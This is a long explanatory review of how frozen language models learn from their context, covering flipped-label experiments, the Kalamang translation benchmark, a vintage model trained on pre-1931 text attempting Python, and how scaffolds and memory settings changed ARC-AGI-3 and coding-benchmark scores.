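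The same arithmetic helps with the puzzle about random labels. About half of them fit S and half fit F, so the evidence cancels and the prior determines the answer, much as Min and colleagues found. Add a hypothesis R, that the labels are coin tosses, and give it the same prior odds of one to a million against S. A pair of labels with one right and one wrong has probability 0.25 under R and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under S, so each pair multiplies the odds on R by about 2.8. After 16 examples, the odds are still about 280 to 1 against R. After 32, they are about 13 to 1 in favour of R. The numbers are invented, but they show how an experiment with 16 examples could miss an effect that appears in longer prompts.

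Real models need more examples than this suggests. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the log-odds after N consistent examples as b + γN^(1−α), where b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly extra examples lose force. The model changes sides at:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

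With b = −6, γ = 0.95 and α = 0, the formula gives the seven examples above, and raising α to 0.5 increases the number to about 40. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula mainly to shifts in a model's apparent character, but they saw a similar pattern when they reassigned the labels in a financial sentiment task for Llama-3.1-8B.

When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples, the predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last, whereas simply adding up the examples would give the same result in any order. They point out that this is a problem for controlling a model's behaviour with instructions at the start of a prompt, since later input could outweigh them.

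No number of examples can overcome a prior of exactly zero. If P(F) = 0, the odds on F start at 0, and 0 × 9ⁿ is 0 for any n. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming in their proof that the model already gives the right concept some probability. On this account, context can only select from what the model already treats as possible. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) used a different theoretical framework in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* and similarly concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Swapping two labels is so simple that its prior in a large language model is probably never zero. It is harder to tell whether a wholly new skill has a zero prior, because that depends on how far the prior extends beyond the tasks in training.

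### Running a learning procedure on the examples

On the other main account, the network's layers carry out a general learning procedure, which could work on tasks that training never included. Researchers have mostly studied this with numbers instead of words. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to continue lists of inputs and outputs. Each list came from a hidden linear function with 20 inputs and its own coefficients. Work of this kind found that trained transformers could match the benchmark, least squares, which is the standard method for fitting such functions.

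*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how a layer could do something like this with its weights fixed. Suppose the layer's calculation includes a temporary rule, ŷ = w·x, with w starting at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors of the examples changes w by ηΣyᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size with constants folded in. The prediction for a new input x is then:

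ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the context, can calculate this sum. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up their outputs, giving closer matches more weight. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6, the correct answer for y = 2x. The temporary w disappears when the calculation ends.

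This shows that a simplified form of attention can imitate a step of gradient descent, but not that large language models work this way. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* disputes that transformers learn these standard methods even in the simple numerical setting.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that which account fits depends on the variety of tasks in pretraining. They trained transformers on linear functions with eight inputs and varied how many different functions appeared in training. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved as if the answer had to come from one of them, and it did very well on those functions but badly on new ones. With more, it began to handle new functions too, and the decisive change came between 16,384 and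 32,768. Below that threshold, more training on the same functions made the model behave more as if they were the only possible answers, while above it, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression, a variant of least squares that can fit any linear function.

Ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a prior spread over all linear functions instead of a finite list, so the two accounts differ largely in how wide the prior is. Above the threshold, a function that never appeared in training could still have a non-zero prior, and the model could learn it from a few examples. Enough variety in training can therefore produce a method that works beyond the tasks the model was trained on. However, the new tasks were still linear functions with eight inputs, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same transformer to learn a different kind of function.

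### Newer models and harder tests

Recent repeats of the flipped-label test have given conflicting results for small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were normal. When they were reversed, it gave the original label 47.4% of the time and the reversed one 52.6%. Krishna Kumar's main measure of success counts only answers that match both the original and the reversed label. No answer can do that when there are only two labels, so any model would score zero. The split looks more like a prior that eight examples had weakened but not overturned.

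*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion weights improved on text-understanding tasks when given reversed examples. Some of these were state-space models, which process text by updating a running summary and have no attention. Models with attention improved most as examples were added, but attention evidently isn't essential, so the gradient-descent construction cannot be the full explanation. Models can also override priors about images. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples greatly raised the probability that Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 models assigned to the right answer for images that contradicted their training, and changed little on ordinary images.

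*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that labels matter a lot when every example has the same one. Six models with up to 8 billion weights processed eight examples with the same label, followed by an item from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when both labels appeared equally often. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label, and 0% when all eight did. In a small Llama model, the middle layers contained the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Random labels may therefore do little harm partly because every possible answer still appears among them.

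Liu also gave models a mixture of five nonsense labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the correct ordinary word. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, arguing that varied nonsense should count as uninformative. That conclusion seems too strong, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, even if they don't indicate which one.

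Tests that use film reviews or animals make it hard to tell new learning from old knowledge, so some researchers use only invented material. One prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) pairs "kludom trolom blidom" with "quil" and "tratak grodak gridak" with "zorp", and the only clue is how the words end. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), De Wynter ran a much larger test of this kind, with nine tasks and 1.89 million predictions for each of four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The tasks included checking whether one string of arbitrary symbols was the reverse of another and whether a series of moves led out of a maze. De Wynter counts a model as having learned a task only if it also does well on inputs from a different distribution than the examples.

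By that standard, the models learned, but not robustly. Averaged over the models, accuracy with the best prompt was 94% for spotting a pattern in a string, close to the 95% maximum set by deliberate labelling errors. It was only 61% for reversed strings and 63% for the maze, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A small, conventionally trained neural network reached 95% at checking whether a string had an even number of zeros, compared with 80% for the language models. The comparison is a little unfair, since the conventional methods had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100 in a prompt.

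Performance usually peaked with 50 to 100 examples, far more than people often put in a prompt. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy began very low but approached that of normal prompts as the number of examples grew, which fits the idea that evidence eventually outweighs a model's initial assumptions. GPT-4o also did at least as well on average when every example had the negative label, whereas Liu found that performance collapsed. GPT-4o's size may have helped, as may the task descriptions in most of these prompts.

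These results shift the dispute from whether in-context learning is real to how far it extends. With a hundred examples, a model can learn a rule that training never scored, but the examples all concern that one rule, and the model loses it when the prompt ends. None of these experiments tests whether learning one rule makes the next easier to learn. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer, because experimenters could not control those steps. De Wynter expects such models to do better on these tasks but still have trouble with complex ones and with inputs unlike their examples.

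## A grammar book and a model from 1930: learning what training never contained

Invented words keep old knowledge out of a test, but the rules built from them are small. To find out whether a frozen model can learn something substantial, researchers need a real subject, such as a language or a technology, that its training text did not cover. Otherwise, a prompt about the subject may only bring out what the model already knew, as the examples in many of the film-review tests did. Any gain on a subject missing from the training text has to come from the prompt, with help from general skills the model learned elsewhere.

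Such subjects are scarce because of contamination, meaning the training data already contained the test material or something close to it. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and developers rarely publish a full list of sources. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* explains that a large model has probably processed some text in most of the languages on the web, so nobody can tell how much of a good translation came from the prompt. Researchers could train a new model with one language left out, but many abilities appear only in large models, which are expensive to train. It is easier to choose a subject the web barely covers, or to train a smaller model on text older than the subject.

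### Translating Kalamang from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia. It has no close relative with many speakers, and there was almost no Kalamang text on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using material in its context. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the material as a grammar of the language, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Eline Visser wrote the grammar, which is about 500 pages long, for linguists rather than language learners. Most models' context windows in 2023 were too small for the whole grammar, so Tanzer and colleagues also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

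The benchmark's score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the correct version, R is the share of the correct version's sequences that occur in the translation, and β is usually 2, which gives R more weight. A perfect match scores 100. Even a bad translation scores above zero, because some letters match by chance.

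In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) collected the early results for translation from English into Kalamang and reran the test with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose context window can hold the whole book.

| Translator | Material on Kalamang | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 2023 | Parts of the material | 45.8 |
| Human learner | All of it | 57.0 |
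| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All of it | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar only | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs only | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |

Visser's grammar is free to download, so newer models may well have trained on it. GPT-4.1's score without any material is a useful check for this contamination. It scored 17.4, which suggests that it could do very little with Kalamang until the material was in its context. Adding the material raised its score by 41 points.

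The human learner was Tanzer, who knew no Kalamang when he started. According to NLP News, he spent more than ten hours reading the grammar, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. When Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, it announced that the model had learned to translate about as well as a person learning from the same material. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* compared this claim to earlier headlines about machines matching human translators.

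The model and the person scored about the same, but both were beginners. The 2-point difference is smaller than the statistical error, which Shaw and colleagues estimate at about 3 points for similar scores. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) raise other problems in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. There were only 50 test sentences in each direction, and they were short and easy. Tanzer may have learned from the test sentences as he went along. In Google's own evaluation, a person who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rated both the model's translations and their own.

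### Grammar or example sentences

A grammar book contains both explanations, such as how a verb changes with its subject, and translated sentences that illustrate them. Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang book into about 18,000 tokens of example sentences and word pairs and about 81,000 tokens of explanation, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

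| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations added nothing to the examples for translation into English. They seem to have added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but the whole book also contains more of the words needed to translate the test sentences. Aycock and colleagues found that a prompt's score depended closely on how many of those words it included, which accounted for the apparent benefit of the explanations. When they set out the examples more neatly, with a literal gloss under each word, the score rose to 33.7 without any explanations. It reached 38.9 with a prompt of about 800 tokens containing only the five most relevant examples for each word in the sentence.

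After fine-tuning on the book's sentence pairs, a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost exactly what Gemini scored with the whole book in its context.

So the Kalamang results resemble the labelling experiments more than the benchmark's title suggests. The model picked up words and patterns from many examples, and there is little sign that it read about a rule and then applied it. GPT-4.1's scores support this, since adding the grammar to the sentence pairs raised its score by only 1.5 points. Aycock and colleagues did find some use for grammar when the task was about grammar. Adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples made Gemini up to 3 points better at telling a real sentence from a scrambled one.

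Shaw and colleagues tested whether a person would get more out of the explanations than a model does. They used Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in central Africa but little text online, and scanned a printed grammar from 1981 that models were unlikely to have trained on. A linguist with almost no knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using the grammar and a dictionary, and scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same material and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the sentence pairs. These scores are very low, and Kanuri speakers rarely found the linguist's or the model's sentences as natural as a native speaker's. GPT-4.1 scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a language course, which suggests that its success with Kalamang came partly from easy test sentences. The linguist's low score makes it harder to treat the model's trouble with explanations as a weakness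 peculiar to AI, at least over the time it takes to translate a hundred sentences.

As with the agent that learned to take notes, training can improve the skill of using such material without shaping its content. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on eleven other languages and dialects. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, example sentences and usually passages from a grammar, and the reward was the chrF score of the translation. The model's score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 26 to 35, although this training included no Kalamang. It also improved on Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations worked better for the languages in training, but it made the model much worse at those four.

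In all of these tests, the model translated each sentence separately, so it could not use what it worked out about Kalamang in one answer when writing the next.

### A model whose training text ends in 1930

A model that has trained on hundreds of languages already has experience with verbs, word order and translation, so a new language is only partly new to it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a test further from the training data. The model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Such models are called vintage language models. Digital computers and programming languages did not exist in 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether such a model could learn to write Python from examples in a prompt.

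They used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Each one supplies the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The prompt also contained a few other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. Each model had 100 tries at every problem, and one correct try was enough. This is a generous way to score. If a model has probability p of being right on a single try, it solves the problem with probability

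1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is 63% when p is 1%, and still about 10% when p is 0.1%.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin of each vintage model, with the same architecture but on text from the web, which includes a lot of code. The vintage models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. All of the vintage models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program already in the prompt.

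The best example concerns a cipher. The prompt included a complete function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie's answer repeats the working line with one character changed. Without some unnecessary brackets, the two lines are:

```
encode:  chr((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a"))
decode:  chr((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26 + ord("a"))
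```

`ord` turns a letter into a number, with "a" as 97, and `chr` turns a number back into a letter. Subtracting 97 gives each letter a number from 0 to 25, and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so counting past "z" starts again at "a". To encode "y", which is 121, the first line calculates 121 + 5 − 97 = 29. The remainder is 3, and 3 + 97 = 100, which is "d". To decode "d", talkie's line calculates 100 − 5 − 97 = −2. In Python, the remainder is 24, and 24 + 97 = 121, which is "y". In some other programming languages the remainder would be −2 and the answer would be wrong, so talkie's edit worked partly because of a Python rule that the encoding function did not show.

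Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests some understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, but talkie could have got the idea from its training. People wrote about ciphers long before 1931, and arithmetic books explained that subtraction undoes addition. The prompt only had to supply the notation, and the model could copy nearly all of that. In 100 tries, it could also have varied a copied line and got the right answer by luck.

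Two flaws in the training data make the results harder to interpret, and they bias the results in opposite directions. The first, scanning errors, probably made the vintage models look worse than they should. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A web-trained twin doesn't have these errors in its data, so the missing code doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models.

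The other flaw is leakage of later text, which could have made the vintage models look better. It can come from a modern book catalogued with the wrong date, or from an old book with a new introduction. An earlier 7-billion-weight version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's laws of the 1930s, and the 13-billion version has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If text about these got through the filter, a few pages about computers may have too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found web addresses and fragments of HTML, the code behind web pages, in their own old texts and removed them before training. Leakage on this scale couldn't teach a model to program well, but talkie's successes are so slight that even a little might have contributed to them.

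A larger vintage model would help show whether the slow improvement continues. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. In June, Luo and colleagues released a model with a 1913 cutoff, but it has only 7.24 billion weights, and talkie was the largest of the vintage models they compared it with. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark from September that tests how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight version of talkie.

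### Could a frozen model learn linear algebra from a textbook?

Byrnes proposed a much harder test in March 2026. Researchers would train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail and could not develop the subject any further.

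The prediction follows from his view that a model with fixed weights has to interpret its context afresh for every token, in a limited number of steps. A typical sentence in the textbook relates one unfamiliar thing, such as an eigenvector, to another, such as a matrix, so only a reader who already understands something of both can follow it.

The number of steps is limited because a language model processes text in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. The fourth layer can use what the third layer computed about an earlier word, but not what the seventh did. A longer text therefore gives the model more to process in parallel without giving it a longer chain of reasoning. If the model needs several layers to form the idea of a matrix, and several more to build matrix multiplication from that, it may run out of layers before it can form the idea of an eigenvector.

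This is part of a broader argument about what continual learning requires. Byrnes's main example is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its own weights over millions of steps. Suppose someone trains a network like a language model to predict that program's moves as the program improves, then freezes the network and lets it play on. Byrnes doesn't think the frozen network would keep improving as the original program would, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without making any. He accepts that a frozen model might imitate what a person learns in a minute, but not what a person learns over twenty years in a profession, however long the model's context.

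The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes about notes replied that this limit applies only to a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning, the result of the last layer becomes a word, and that word goes back in at the first layer. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest possible chain of steps is

L × T

so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could in principle go through a million steps in a row.

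Byrnes answered that whatever the model writes is more text in the context, like the textbook, which presumably has good explanations already. If no textbook could make eigenvectors understandable within one pass through the layers, he argued, adding the model's notes wouldn't help. He would expect the same failure with notes by Arthur Cayley, one of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

Both sides agree about how the network works but disagree about whether an explanation can shorten the chain. For instance, someone who has never heard of matrices can follow most of the sentence "an eigenvector is a direction that a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning it", because stretching and turning are familiar. If every new idea had a description like this, the first few layers might be able to use it at once. Byrnes's argument depends on there being some ideas that no such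 description explains well enough, while the commenter's depends on a model being able to find the descriptions. Another participant pointed out that a written word carries far less information than the network's internal state, so much of what the last layer computes never gets back to the first.

Other commenters offered experiments as counterexamples. In one, a network trained on records of another program's learning seemed to learn new control tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes objected that the network might only have learned good strategies from the records, like someone who beats a video game quickly after watching a friend work out how. He wanted to see it find a better strategy than the original program had found. The commenter who cited the experiment conceded that the experiment's main graph didn't show this.

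Byrnes also cited experience with ordinary models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which he takes as a sign that models need to get their concepts from training. He wrote that mathematicians had not found models inventing useful new concepts, but this was before the long mathematical runs later in 2026.

### How far talkie tests the dispute

Talkie's training left out modern computing, so it is one of the closest things so far to the experiment Byrnes described. Programming also has the kind of structure he had in mind, since a useful program combines variables, functions, loops and lists, and each is hard to explain without some of the others. As Byrnes would predict, the vintage models succeeded only where they could copy a pattern or write a single line.

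But a weak model would also fail, whatever the truth about context and weights, and talkie is weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues gave several models three standard tests of science questions and common sense. On the easier science questions, talkie got 55.8%, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, got 50.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, got 77.4%. Some of the questions assume knowledge from after 1930, which puts talkie at a disadvantage, but it is clearly much weaker than the models the commenters had in mind.

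Unlike a textbook, the prompts also gave examples of Python without explaining how it works. In the cipher problem, talkie answered without writing out any reasoning. The commenter's main claim was that written reasoning removes the limit on steps, so an experiment without it can't count against that claim. The linear algebra version of the test wouldn't work with talkie, because mathematicians had been publishing on matrices for decades before 1931.

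The steady improvement with scale is the result that counts most against Byrnes's view, though only slightly. It may mean that larger models will eventually write programs that combine several new ideas, or only that they get better at copying and adjusting the examples. Problems that can't be solved by a small edit to the examples would help distinguish these explanations. A fairer test would give a much stronger vintage model, trained in written reasoning, a full Python textbook and let it write as many notes as it liked before attempting such problems.

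## Scaffolds around a fixed model: from early estimates to ARC-AGI-3

Talkie made 100 separate attempts at each programming problem, but it could not run its code, read the error message and try again. With the right scaffold, a model can do this, keep a record of what has failed and work on one problem for hours. People also keep writing better scaffolds after a model's release, so a system may later do things that it could not do when its developer tested it.

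### Early estimates in units of training compute

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to work out how much such improvements were worth. They gathered published results on "post-training enhancements", meaning any technique that improves a model after its initial training. The results came from many different benchmarks, so they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, would have to grow to give the same improvement:

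CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute a model would need to reach the improved score without the enhancement. Suppose doubling the compute adds 4 points on some benchmark and a scaffold adds 12. The scaffold's gain then equals that from 12 ÷ 4 = 3 doublings, which is a 2³ = 8-fold increase in compute.

The answer depends heavily on how many points each doubling of compute adds. If a doubling added only 1 point, the same 12 points would equal about 4,000 (2¹²) times the compute. Davidson and colleagues could often set only a minimum, by finding a small model with an enhancement that beat a bigger model without it. For example, GPT-3.5 running inside LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible solutions and tests them, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on HumanEval, the set of programming problems that talkie attempted. GPT-4 had taken an estimated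 ten times as much training compute, so LATS was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold.

| Type of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Does it change weights? | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | Yes | Unchanged |
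| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | No | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | No | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model, trained to rate 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | Yes, in the rating model | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | Yes | Unchanged |

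Only the prompting and scaffolding examples leave the model's weights unchanged. The others involve retraining, though usually less than 1% as much as the original training. Many of the gains were narrow. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They also could not measure the improvement on tasks that a bare model could not do at all, such as playing Minecraft, because there was no starting score to improve on. Still, they thought the overall pattern was clear enough to matter for safety. They suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, since later enhancements might make it more capable.

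### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Three years later, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a much more direct test, a benchmark of small computer games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player sees the grid and a few possible actions, but isn't told what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, left out words, numbers and familiar symbols and tried to make every game unlike existing ones, so a model can't simply recall the rules from its training. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered including a game only if at least two people finished it.

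The score for a level depends on how efficiently the player completes it:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a fairly good human player needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Because the score depends on efficiency as well as on levels solved, a model could finish every level and still get only 11% if it needed three times as many actions as the human. Cutting that to one and a half times would raise the score to 44%, so some jumps on this benchmark look more dramatic than the change in the model's play.

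At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize tested models with minimal software, using a prompt of a few sentences and no tools, because it did not want scores to reflect the ingenuity of the scaffold's builder. Its own tests supported this concern. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build scaffolds using only three of the public games, then tested those scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

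The first result makes it unlikely that the model lacked the ability to play. Given a suitable strategy, it evidently could see the grid, follow the rules and plan. But the second result shows that the same strategy was of little use in a different game.

### What the adapted setup adds

By the autumn, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for some models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, this means keeping the private reasoning that the model generates before each move, and compacting long conversations, as Codex does. The Provider Adapter supplies no hints about the games. Tools such as code execution are off by default under ARC Prize's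 testing policy.

OpenAI had made the case for these two features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly on the official test, so OpenAI's staff looked through the records of its games to find out why. The official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated only about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between companies fair.

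The effect was even larger with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested the model at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
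| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With the adapter, it hardly mattered how much the model thought before each move, but without it, more thinking generally helped, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much. The top row is odd because the adapter still added more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two setups handle the history, must explain much of that gain.

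The adapter improved scores and also lowered the cost of the test at maximum effort, from about $26,000 in the Standard harness to $17,000. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. LATS, by contrast, used 80 times the computation to achieve its gain.

It isn't clear that the adapter should count as adding ability. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in its products, so the Standard harness removes something the model learned to rely on. Training feedback had shaped the skill of building on earlier reasoning, but it had not supplied the rules of each new game, which the model discovered by playing. Later levels depend on what the player learned in earlier ones, so these discoveries built on one another, but only until the game ended.

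Much of the benefit of more elaborate scaffolds also seems to come from memory. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a scaffold that gives a coding agent a log of everything it has seen and done in a game, which it can search by writing code. The agent scored 18.0 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the log than without it. Adding a permanent workspace and note-writing tools to the log helped little.

### New models or new setups?

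In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so with the provider adapter, and scored 70.3% in the Standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The top score had risen 99.5 points since March. About 70 of those points came with new models in the Standard harness, and the other 30 came from switching to the adapter.

But that split depends on which of the two changes comes first. One could also start by giving the March model a better setup, as several groups did with older models.

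| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, record compacted | Scaffold with code tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | 42.4% (PRO-LONG) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 95.4% (Schema) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | |

If we count from Opus 4.6 with PRO-LONG, the setup accounts for 42 points and newer models for 58. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol to a scaffold called Schema added 82 points by itself, which would leave very little for later models to add.

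The Schema result needs some discounting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a scaffold that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far in the game, and use it to plan moves. The team tested the scaffold on the 25 public games, which anyone can study. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. ARC Prize had warned in March about relying on public-game scores, and released software that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, whose developers have a product to promote, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

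Scores on hidden games are more informative, because nobody could build a scaffold around them. ARC Prize ran a competition in which systems played such games offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the leading companies' models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival system that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open-weights model in Codex on a single graphics card. The agent tested ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that outlasted its context window. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, though one of the two kinds of submission used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. These scores are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's in the Standard harness, so a good scaffold can make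 up for much of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one.

A scaffold can't fully make up for a weaker model. In PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4%, while the later Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4% with a full allowance of actions and the better of two attempts. The extra attempt explains some of the 55-point gap, but much of it must come from the model.

A new model may also score better because its developers trained it on many similar puzzles, rather than because it has become better at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design, because Google's Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but nobody outside the companies knows what the newer models were trained on.

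### Coding agents and METR's tests

Scaffolds usually make less difference in programming. The standard tests are versions of SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix a real problem in existing software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, or about 18% of the possible improvement. But the same paper cites gaps of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a small version of the benchmark.

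Gaps that large can come from how a scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The paper also points out that few comparisons check whether changing the scaffold moves a score more than rerunning the same one does. In its own tests, some scaffolds did help particular models, by 14 points in one case, but a scaffold that helped one model could hold back another.

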